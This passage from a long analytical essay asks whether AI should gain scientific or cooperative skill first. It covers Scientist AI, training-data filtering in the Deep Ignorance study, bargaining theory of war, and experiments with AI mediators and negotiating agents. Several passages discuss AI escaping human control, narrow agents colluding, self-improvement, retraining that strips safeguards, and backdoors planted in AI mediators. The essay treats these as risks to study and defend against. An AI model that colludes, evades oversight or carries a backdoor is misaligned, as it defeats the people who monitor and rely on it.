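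### Specialists and generalists

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write that narrow AI systems have become more competent than people at predicting protein structures, playing chess and detecting cancer in medical images. They argue that such systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge an AI would need to escape human control, and that they can outperform powerful general systems in their specialties.

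These successes show that an AI can have great technical ability without a model of people, but not that it could do a scientist's whole job without one. Researchers chose the problem for AlphaFold, collected the data and decided what to do with its predictions. A system that did all this itself would need to judge which diseases matter and which experiments a hospital would permit.

The leading systems are also general for a scientific reason. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have seen for more than a decade that learning systems benefit enormously from a wide variety of tasks and subjects, because knowledge of one field lets a system reason by analogy in another. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he expects general systems to prevail because people will prefer them to narrow ones in a growing number of fields, and he doesn't think the returns to generality have peaked.

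Dafoe allowed for exceptions. A model that writes software, for example, doesn't seem to need to know history. Even if reading history helped it learn, developers might later distil most of that knowledge out to make the model smaller and more efficient. Wiblin suggested that if developers put more effort into specialised models, the best model for one subject might no longer be the best for others.

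The software model in Dafoe's example starts as a generalist and then specializes. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar route to safe narrow AI. A safe general system would write training examples in one field, and developers would train a narrow system on them. They would choose the field so that the narrow system had no expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking. The narrow system could then be superhuman in its field but unable to escape human control by itself.

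This is a plausible way to get a scientific AI that knows little about people, but it requires first building a general system that does know about people and making it safe. The technical-first plan was supposed to postpone that problem. Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow agents with complementary skills, such as one good at hacking and another at persuasion, might collude, or that a narrow AI might find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

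How tightly scientific and social ability are linked is an empirical question, and Dafoe thinks researchers should keep track of it. The obvious method, testing many models to see whether the two abilities rise together, can mislead. Three language models, each larger than the last, might score 40, 60 and 80 on a science test and 35, 55 and 75 on a test of social understanding. Reading about people may make a model better at science. It may also be that larger models learn more of everything in their training data, and that a model that had never read about people would do just as well at science.

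The scores fit both explanations, because all three models learned from the same mixture of text. Separating them would require training the largest model again without the text about people. If it still scored about 80 on science, developers could have the scientific ability without the social one. If its score fell to 65, the text about people must have contributed to its scientific ability.

### Removing a subject from the training data

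*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind on a much smaller subject. It removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data and measured what else the model lost. It focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers usually add safeguards after training a model, and a few hundred steps of further training are often enough to undo them. A model that never learned the dangerous material might be harder to corrupt.

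The filter worked in two stages. First, a simple program searched the training data for key terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents passed without further checks. A small neural network then checked whether those with at least two of the terms were really about the unwanted subject. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that went into training.

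O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cruder version that skipped the second stage and deleted every document with at least two of the terms. This version removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the neural network only in the final phase, where it removed about 5 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which made them small compared with the leading models of the time. The standard test of the subject is multiple-choice with four options, but a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version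 in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

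For this subject, the answer resembles the case in which the science score stays at 80. A model can lose a specialised area of biology without becoming noticeably worse at other things, and the gap can persist despite considerable efforts to restore the knowledge. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to shape a model's capabilities through its training data. Some leading developers also say that they filter harmful material from their data, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

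Filtered models still did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic, largely prevented this. However, no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

This gap would be much more serious for a model that was supposed to know nothing about people. A model is exposed to dangerous biology only when somebody supplies it, but it gets information about people whenever they use it. Each request reflects something a person wants, and a long conversation is a detailed sample of how that person thinks.

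Psychology would be harder to remove from the training data than dangerous biology, which has its own vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents. Information about beliefs, motives and feelings is everywhere, from novels and news reports to court judgments and hotel complaints, and much of it is in ordinary words such as "wanted" and "afraid". Even in physics papers, researchers answer the doubts they expect from reviewers. A keyword filter would flag almost every document, and deleting the flagged ones would remove most of the science too. Designers would have to rewrite the documents instead, as MIRI suggested for medical papers, and check that the new versions no longer revealed much about their authors.

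A filter that is good enough for biology could be far too weak for psychology. Suppose that 60 per cent of a 550-billion-token collection reveals something about how people think. This share is invented, but it may well be too low. A filter that caught 99 per cent of that text would miss 3.3 billion tokens, about eleven times the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the missing biology. To miss no more than 305 million, the filter would have to catch more than 99.9 per cent. The comparison is rough, because their text was all on one subject, while the text a filter missed would be scattered and often trivial.

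A model could also work out missing psychology more easily than missing biology. It can't deduce a particular virus's properties from history or chemistry, but it might deduce a lot about people from the general concept of an agent and a few examples, because people's wants and beliefs explain much of their behaviour.

Researchers would have trouble telling whether such a filter had worked. O'Brien and colleagues checked for side effects using questions about law, history and philosophy, and a test of predicting how everyday situations are likely to continue. A model without knowledge of psychology should do badly on many of these, so a low score could mean either that the filter had removed the intended knowledge or that it had damaged the model's reasoning in general.

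A narrower filter might be practical. Developers could remove manuals on interrogation, sales technique and propaganda, along with research on how people check the work of AI systems. These subjects have their own vocabulary, as dangerous biology does, which could make them easier to filter out. The model would have less expert knowledge of how to manipulate people, but it would keep an ordinary understanding of them, which is far more than Yudkowsky had in mind for the behaviorist genie. A capable model might also work out some of the missing techniques for itself.

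Another option is to train the AI on different data. Kumar and Garrabrant think that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves show that training in simulation can work when the rules are simple and a computer can check who has won. Chemistry and medicine are harder to simulate, and most of what people know about them is in text.

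### An AI that explains people but has no goals

Bengio and colleagues' main proposal, Scientist AI, is a system that has knowledge of people but no goals. They see the greatest danger in agency, meaning the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. A Scientist AI would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

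Scientist AI could study people as thoroughly as proteins. Its developers would train it to explain human behaviour, whereas current language models learn to imitate it and then to please their users. Bengio and colleagues point out that a scientist can model an agent without acting like one. On their account, a system could therefore learn how deception works and predict when another AI will deceive, even if the system itself has no goal that deception would serve.

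Scientist AI is meant to serve partly as a guardrail for AI agents that others build anyway. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. Because written safety rules are ambiguous, it would consider every plausible reading of them. Suppose an agent proposes sending a letter to a hospital's patients, and the limit is a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule against causing distress. If the chance is 0.2 per cent on one plausible reading of "distress" and 3 per cent on another, the guardrail blocks the letter. A system trained only on science could not make this judgement, because it would not have learned what upsets people. STEM AI and Scientist AI are both meant to accelerate research safely, but only Scientist AI could help to supervise other systems in this way.

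Predictions can influence people. A forecast that a candidate will win may change how people vote, and a system that learned to forecast accurately might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the AI answer as if it did not exist, or as if its answers had no effect on the world. They would also keep its training objective independent of what happens after it answers, so that it gained nothing by influencing events.

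If this worked, it would answer much of Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about reviewers. Scientist AI could predict what reviewers like, but its training would not reward it for winning their approval. Their worry about unexpected agents is harder to dismiss, because Scientist AI would predict people in great detail, and its designers would have to make sure that no planner inside a prediction gained control of the answers. Bengio and colleagues propose several methods for keeping agency out, but their paper is a research plan and does not test a finished system.

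Scientist AI would also protect the public from its users less well than an AI that was ignorant of people. A lobbyist could ask it which of a hundred letters was most likely to change a minister's mind, send that letter, and come back with the reply. The AI would have no goal of its own, but together with the lobbyist it would form a very persuasive agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold answers whose influence would break ethical guidelines, such as answers that would sway an election. This safeguard works only while the system's operators leave the second copy switched on.

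## Why might cooperative skill need to come first?

A purely scientific AI could produce inventions much faster than people could agree on how to use them. This mismatch is central to the case Dafoe made to 80,000 Hours. He said that accelerating technical progress would bring great benefits, but also disruptions that might arrive faster than people could adapt. The world already has serious cooperation problems, and he would rather have AI that helps solve them.

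Dafoe also argued that alignment is not enough. If researchers solved it completely, every AI would do what its operator intended, but rival great powers would then have powerful AI systems serving conflicting aims. If researchers solved only 90 per cent of it, people could trust AI within certain limits but not beyond them, and governments that could coordinate would be able to stay within those limits. Dafoe therefore called global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient condition for a good outcome. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because well-coordinated governments could all be wrong about where the limits are, but his argument requires only that coordination make a good outcome much more likely.

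Some disruptions happen without hostile intent. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms that made sense in normal conditions reacted to one another and caused trillions of dollars in paper losses before emergency rules stopped trading. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, worries that automated forces could escalate a conflict in a similar way. Dafoe and colleagues recall that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a diplomatic message could take more than 12 hours to process. Washington and Moscow then set up a hotline, but even that would be too slow for a crisis that lasted only a few minutes.

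### The value of a head start

Dafoe expects almost any AI programme to produce some cooperative skill as a by-product, and he is betting on getting more of it sooner. He compares this to alignment research, which also speeds up work that developers would do to some extent anyway. The initial investment was modest. The 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues led to a foundation with $15 million.

The case for putting cooperative skill first depends on a forecast that it would otherwise come too late, which people who hold the by-product view dispute. Suppose a destabilising weapon will arrive in six years, and AI that can reliably check whether a country has built it will arrive in eight. Getting the checking AI one year sooner would halve the dangerous gap, and getting it two years sooner would close it. If that AI would arrive in four years anyway, the same investment would achieve much less.

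*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which the research organisation Forethought describes as work in progress, makes a broader version of the argument. Once AI can do AI research by itself, technical progress could become extremely fast, while people would still think at roughly their current speed. Decision-makers could keep up for longer if AI helped them. Forethought therefore proposes accelerating AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, teaching, and finding trades or treaties that benefit every side. Ideally, AI would be superhuman at these tasks before anyone built more dangerous systems.

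Most of this list is not cooperative skill in the strict sense, since a forecasting system, for example, can be excellent without being able to negotiate. But Forethought makes an argument that applies particularly to negotiating tools, that a country can benefit when its rival has them too. If both use AI that is good at finding mutually beneficial treaties, both gain, so, unlike with better missiles, neither has much reason to keep the technology from the other.

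Forethought and MIRI both fear AI that can do AI research. MIRI also fears AI that understands the game theory of conflict, but Forethought wants AI that understands conflicts well enough to help settle them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that people have some control over when such tools arrive and needn't wait for general AI progress to produce them.

### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

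Dafoe and colleagues use small games to show what each of their four components of cooperation contributes. In one game, two researchers each choose between problem C and problem D. The first is happy to work on either, as long as they work together. The second prefers C regardless of what the first chooses. Both do best if both choose C, but if the first doesn't know the second's preference, they may end up working on different problems. The only component they lack is *understanding*. An AI assistant that had read the second researcher's earlier papers might predict that the second will choose C, and the first could then safely choose C too.

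In another game, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone does worst. Each may therefore choose the hare, even though both understand the game, because neither is sure what the other will do. *Communication* solves this problem. If one hunter says he will hunt the stag and the other believes him, both have good reason to hunt it.

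Communication is harder when interests conflict, because each side can use what it learns against the other. Dafoe suggested putting two AI delegates in a sealed "box", where they bargain for their owners and reveal only the proposed deal, or that there is none. Suppose a small company is selling a patent. It would accept €2 million because it is running out of cash, and the buyer would pay €4 million because its own research has failed. Neither would admit this in an ordinary negotiation. Inside the box, their delegates can disclose everything and perhaps settle on €3 million, and the owners learn only the price.

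The box prevents leaks, but the buyer and seller can still lie to their own delegates. If the delegates always split the difference between the two limits, the seller can raise the price to €3.7 million by telling its delegate that it needs €3.4 million. But if the buyer also lies, by giving a limit of €3.2 million, the delegates find no acceptable price, and the two sides lose a deal that would have created €2 million of value. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which describes a similar system with a neutral mediator, concedes that lying will sometimes benefit a party unless the designers give up many good deals. Delegates could inspect the seller's bank account, but it would be harder to check how badly the buyer wanted the patent.

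The players in the prisoner's dilemma lack *commitment*. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 1.5, and the cooperator loses 0.5. Whatever the other does, a player gets 0.5 more by betraying, so understanding and talking don't help. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by betraying, so it will cooperate.

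AI could help to make such promises binding. Two AI developers might both be tempted to skip an expensive safety test. Each could leave a deposit with an automated contract, and an AI system could examine their records to decide whether they had done the test. A developer who skipped it would lose the deposit. With the payoffs above, any deposit worth more than 0.5 makes it best for each developer to do the test, whatever the other does. This works only if both trust the AI's verdict and neither can get its deposit back by other means.

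Dafoe and colleagues use *institutions* to mean the rules and customs that make cooperation easier for a whole group. A country that reports a disease outbreak promptly may lose trade and tourists, so it has a reason to hide the outbreak. Governments could ask an AI to design a compensation scheme that rewards honest reporting. They would choose the aims, and the AI would test thousands of possible rules on simulated countries that looked for ways to cheat. Dafoe and colleagues recommend research on this division of labour but point out that the best-performing rules may be hard to understand. Ordinary voting may appeal to people partly because it is simple.

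### How rapid change can break the peace

Political scientists have worked out in some detail how a rapid technical advance could cause a war. They start from the fact that war is expensive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that rational leaders might fail to reach one for essentially two reasons. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or the sides may be unable to commit to a deal.

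Fearon illustrates the information problem with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they were almost certain that they could win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. A sealed negotiation could have helped with the need for secrecy, because the delegates could have examined the plan without passing it on. But the Tsar would still have had to trust a machine's assessment that his army was weaker than he thought.

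Commitment problems can cause war even when nobody has any secrets. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 100 now and 400 later. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 from the war. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 500 − 10 = 240 to each. But both know that new technology is making one state stronger, and that the other will have only a 20 per cent chance of winning if they fight later.

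The rising state would like to promise the declining state a fair share of the later pie, but by then it could get 0.8 × 400 − 10 = 310 by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves at most 90 for the declining state. Even if the declining state also gets the whole of the present pie, peace is worth at most 190 to it, compared with 240 for war.

| Course | Worth to the declining state | Worth to the rising state |
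|---|---|---|
| War now | 240 | 240 |
| Peace without a binding deal | At most 190 | At least 310 |
| Binding equal split | 250 | 250 |

The declining state therefore attacks, although both states would have preferred a binding equal split. Fearon stresses that the declining state in this kind of case attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. Here it could secure only 70 by fighting later, so a rising state that bargained hard could leave it with little more than that.

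Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let *D* and *R* be what the declining and rising states can secure by fighting now, *R*′ what the rising state can secure by fighting later, and *B* the value of everything there is to divide. If the states care as much about later gains as present ones, peace breaks down when

*R*′ − *R* > *B* − (*D* + *R*).

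The left side is the rising state's gain in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the gain is 310 − 240 = 70 and the saving is only 500 − 480 = 20.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the later pie comes in four yearly slices of 100, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by 7.5 percentage points a year, reaching 20 per cent in the fifth year instead of the second. In the second year, the rising state could get only 0.575 × 400 − 10 = 220 by fighting, which leaves up to 180 for the declining state. With the first year's 100, peace could be worth 280 to the declining state, more than the 240 from war. Peace can also hold in each later year, because the rising state has time to compensate the declining state for each small loss of power.

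AI could make such shifts both large and fast. Forethought expects that, once AI can do AI research, a small lead could turn into a decisive advantage. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, an essay on military and economic strategy, notes that if one power became confident of winning the race, its adversary might see this as a threat to its existence and strike first. But this argument supports slowing technical change as much as improving cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every step and conclude that governments should stop the race.

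The historical evidence also leaves room for doubt. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon himself says only that German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power made them more willing to risk war in 1914. He finds it hard to argue that this fear caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The example above assumes that one war settles the matter permanently, but a real loser might recover, and the winner would then face the same problem again.

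### What AI could supply, and what needs enforcement

In the example, the states already know which deals would work. Any binding deal worth between 240 and 260 to the declining state would be at least as good as war for both. Real disputes involve many issues at once, and AI could help negotiators find such deals. It could also check whether the parties were keeping them. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes systems that would monitor compliance impartially and look for specific threats, such as a secret weapons programme, without exposing a country's other secrets.

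But an AI that detects a breach may not be able to prevent it. Suppose the rising state hands over the present pie and promises 140 of the later one, which makes the deal worth exactly 240 to the declining state. The rising state would keep 260 later, but it could get 310 by fighting, so the penalty for breaking the deal must be at least 50. An AI monitor could report the breach within seconds, but the declining state would by then be too weak to punish it. An automated contract could hold a deposit of digital money but could not defend a border. People or states would have to supply the penalty, perhaps through sanctions, a defensive alliance, or assets held by a country that the rising state could not intimidate.

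The rising state could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that this can be in its own interest, because it may prevent an attack. If it shared enough technology to keep the declining state's later chance of winning at 35 per cent, the most that peace could be worth to the declining state would rise from 190 to 250. The states would then need no outside enforcer. AI might help calculate how much technology to transfer and verify the transfer, but the rising state's leaders would still have to agree to it.

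Dafoe described a more ambitious solution, which he credited to Carl Shulman. Two rivals' AIs would together build a third AI, each verifying that it had no hidden bias, and the rivals would then hand over power to it. This would supply the missing enforcement, but only after people had given a machine enough power to overrule both governments, which would make a mistake in its design very hard to correct. Wiblin complained that people often end discussions of AI risk by calling for a solution to the commitment problem as if that were a strategy, even though humanity has never solved it. Dafoe agreed that nobody should count on a solution, but thought AI might help more than people realise.

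Timing gives some support to putting cooperative skill first in this example. A binding deal has to be in place before power shifts, because afterwards the rising state has much less reason to sign one. Even a good tool may be useless if it arrives a year too late. But the tools needed early are for verification and enforcement, and many of them require little social skill. Detecting a hidden computing centre, for instance, doesn't require understanding the people who built it. Someone who wants technical ability to come first could therefore support much of this work while still opposing AI that is good at persuasion.

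### Would better tools solve the problem?

Tools are useless if nobody adopts them. A leader who expects to win has little reason to accept a neutral mediator, and an official may not want a machine to take over the negotiations. In its work on coordination tools, Forethought notes that AI arbitration is useful only if courts recognise the decisions or the contracts enforce themselves. It sees this as a reason to start early, because people may need years to build trust and settle the legal questions. That is a good reason to start work on the institutions early, but a weaker reason to make AI a better negotiator early, since the skill couldn't be used until the institutions were ready.

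People may also be right to distrust the tools. According to Forethought, nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes automated negotiation needs, or ensure that a delegate serves its owner's deeper interests rather than telling them what they want to hear. Dafoe and Wiblin discussed backdoors, which are very hard to find and make an AI behave differently when it meets a particular word or situation. A rival would have a strong motive to plant one in an AI mediator, and a government that suspected this would be unwise to show the mediator its war plans.

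Better understanding can even bring a conflict closer. Powell points out that British leaders in the 1930s were at first very unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions. As they learned more, they became convinced that no concessions they were willing to make would satisfy him. More accurate predictions from an AI might have led them to resist sooner, which could have been good but would not have produced an agreement. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* also acknowledges that recognising shared interests does not guarantee that anyone will act on them.

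Many disruptions are not bargaining problems. A lone attacker who uses AI to make a biological weapon does not want a deal. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may have nothing to offer in return for help, however well their delegates negotiate. Cooperation can still matter in both cases, because governments might share warnings of an attack or agree on how to tax AI companies. But most of the protection would come from vaccines and unemployment benefits, and better bargaining would help only to the extent that disagreement was delaying them.

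Early investment could also go into the wrong kind of research. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the Overcooked experiment, reviewed a short article by Dafoe and several co-authors. He agreed that more cooperative AI would be good for the world, and he was most optimistic about AI that helps others to cooperate, but he was less sure how to build it. Dafoe and his co-authors favoured training many agents together by trial and error, while Shah could imagine it being better to refine a large language model using human judgements. Today's AI agents are mostly built on language models, so skills developed in small games may not carry over to them.

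Technical progress may make cooperation easier. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that AI will make people much better at designing and building complex systems, including defences and equipment for verifying treaties. Rivals that could quickly deploy reliable defences would have less to fear from one another and might agree more easily. The essay therefore expects countries to compete in the near term and recommends that they plan for a late switch to cooperation. Waiting would let them use much better technology, but the declining state in the example attacks before that technology arrives.

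## Does AI already help people and their agents reach agreement?

The case for developing cooperative skill early assumes that AI can help people reach agreements they would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people and in a far larger number of negotiations between AI agents, but the trials measure different things. Two neighbours who quarrel about a hedge might sign a statement that they both value good relations. They might also find a deal that gives each of them more of what they want, such as a lower hedge in return for help with cutting it, and they might or might not keep to that deal next spring. An AI could be good at helping them do one of these things without being able to help with the others.

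### Agreeing on a text

Much of the discussion starts from the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The machine used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. Participants ranked the winners and wrote criticisms of the top one, which the machine used to revise it. Each question took about 15 minutes.

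The machine counts rankings rather than scores, which makes exaggeration less useful. Suppose four people give draft A 6 out of 10 and draft B 5, while a fifth gives A 4 and B 6. A wins by 28 points to 26. If the fifth person exaggerates and gives A 0 and B 10, B wins by 30 to 24. With rankings, A wins by four votes to one even if the fifth person exaggerates. That person could still misstate an opinion to distort the machine's predictions, but the participants in these experiments had little reason to.

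Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. So the most useful part of the system is its model of the participants, which predicts what each person will approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about this ability in a system whose work people have to review. It is less worrying when the purpose is to write something that people approve of, but a developer who kept AI ignorant of people would have to do without this kind of mediator.

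To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, which affected the ratings, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, which makes it less likely that they won approval by being vague and avoiding the dispute.

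This is a modest lead over amateurs, although the machine took seconds, compared with several minutes for people. It also ran on Chinchilla, a language model much weaker than today's.

Opinions also moved slightly closer together. The researchers subtracted the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. When people only read and rated one another's opinions, the score didn't change. Opinions converged about as much in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation helped whether a person or a machine did it.

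Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people representative of the UK population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not move. People with the minority view made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their views had 29 per cent of the weight in the machine's first statements and 36 per cent after the round of criticism, so the machine did not simply side with the majority.

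Some critics object to making consensus the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that any choice of what to optimise or how to combine people's preferences assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated such criticism, saying that a group statement can set out a disagreement fairly and that people may endorse it for that reason.

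People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it. The survey asked about the idea without showing people what an AI mediator could do. Those who do take part still have to read and write a great deal, however fast the mediator works. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf.

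### Common ground during a war

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues describe using related methods in a much harder setting. They worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They first held separate online dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel, and then held a joint dialogue.

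Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. One of the two methods for finding common ground scored each statement by its lowest level of support in any group. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another scores 40, so it ranks below a statement supported by 72 and 70 per cent, which scores 70. This stops the largest group from deciding the result. A language model then condensed the best statements, human experts reviewed its wording, and the participants voted again. Each final statement, including five addressed to world leaders, was supported by at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side.

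This is impressive in the circumstances, but AI was only one part of the process. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research, and they had no comparison group that worked without AI. The participants had also already chosen to work for peace. Their agreement shows that peacebuilders on the two sides could find common demands during a war, but it is much weaker evidence about whether their governments could.

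The United Nations has used similar online dialogues closer to official diplomacy. Konya and colleagues count more than 60 since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. The UN envoy Stephanie Williams used them to support the formal ceasefire negotiations in Libya. The software estimates how participants would have voted on statements they never saw, so nobody has to read them all. This helps diplomats find out what people will accept, but the diplomats still negotiate the agreements themselves.

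### Mediating a quarrel

A mediator can also help people find a better deal, which is closer to what Dafoe means by cooperative skill. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested this with a role-played quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer wants a refund, the seller refuses, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Each of the 164 people who played the seller had an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. A language model always played the buyer.

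Both sides could gain from a trade because they cared about different things. The buyer put 57 of its 100 points on a full refund and 14 on keeping its review up. The average seller put about 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting that review removed. If the buyer takes down its review in exchange for a partial refund, worth half as much as a full one, it gains 28.5 points and loses 14 compared with leaving everything as it is. The seller gains 30 and loses about 19.5, so both end up more than 10 points ahead.

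The AI mediators suggested more trades like this than the human ones and were significantly better at reducing negative emotion. They may also have increased joint gains in disputes with plenty of room for trades, but that result was only marginally significant and could easily be due to chance. The mediators could see how both sides had ranked the issues, whereas in a real dispute each side might hide or misstate its priorities, like the patent seller who lies to its own delegate.

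### Agents that bargain for people

Large companies already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals. MIT Sloan (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as examples. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets a company bargain with suppliers that are too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. This could benefit both sides even if the agents are mediocre, because otherwise nobody would negotiate with these suppliers.

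In a tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people competed to write the best instructions for an AI negotiator. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analysed 180,098 negotiations between agents that 278 participants had designed. The agents haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated rental and employment contracts, where both sides could benefit by conceding on one issue in return for a gain on another. A language model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was.

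Warm agents created more joint value and earned more for themselves, mainly because they reached more deals. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and warmth no longer had a clear effect on joint value. As an invented example, suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 of 100 negotiations and earns 10 points from each deal, while a cold agent reaches 70 deals and earns 12 points from each. The warm agent earns 900 points in total and the cold agent 840, even though the warm agent gets worse terms.

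In the tournament, warmth kept the other side talking but did not by itself produce better contracts. The agent with the best overall results reasoned through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making an offer, which looks more like cooperative skill than a cooperative disposition. The tournament compared AI agents only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they created more joint value than people would have.

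*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had AI help with people who had none. In the study, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played once with an AI adviser that suggested moves, once with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and once with a delegate that could take a turn by itself. Players could always ignore the AI.

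In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised this to about 62 per cent, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference. The result for the delegate is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three tools. When players were asked which tool they would like to use again, 44 per cent chose the adviser and 19 per cent chose the delegate.

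The researchers think the adviser failed because people changed or ignored good suggestions, often in favour of safe, even swaps. But players had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI used about 11 of them. With more time, they might have made better use of its advice. The other players also did not know whether an offer came from an AI. Outside the laboratory they might know, and *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) notes that people in experimental games tend to treat AI counterparts less generously than human ones.

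Very different bargaining can also produce similar totals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in this kind of game. People made concessions out of fairness, while the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, much like the accommodating agent that buys flour for the bakery.

In a larger market, an agent also has to find the right partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. An order was worth twice its average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing if it didn't. A customer who paid the average price of $20 for a meal therefore gained $20 if it was suitable, but lost $20 if the restaurant lacked the required outdoor seating. The restaurant received $20 in both cases, so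 the joint gain depended on finding a good match.

When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, two of the models got customers very close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Showing the agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' gains by 4 per cent with one model and 65 per cent with another. The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave businesses that responded quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may search more carefully.

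### Better agents get better prices

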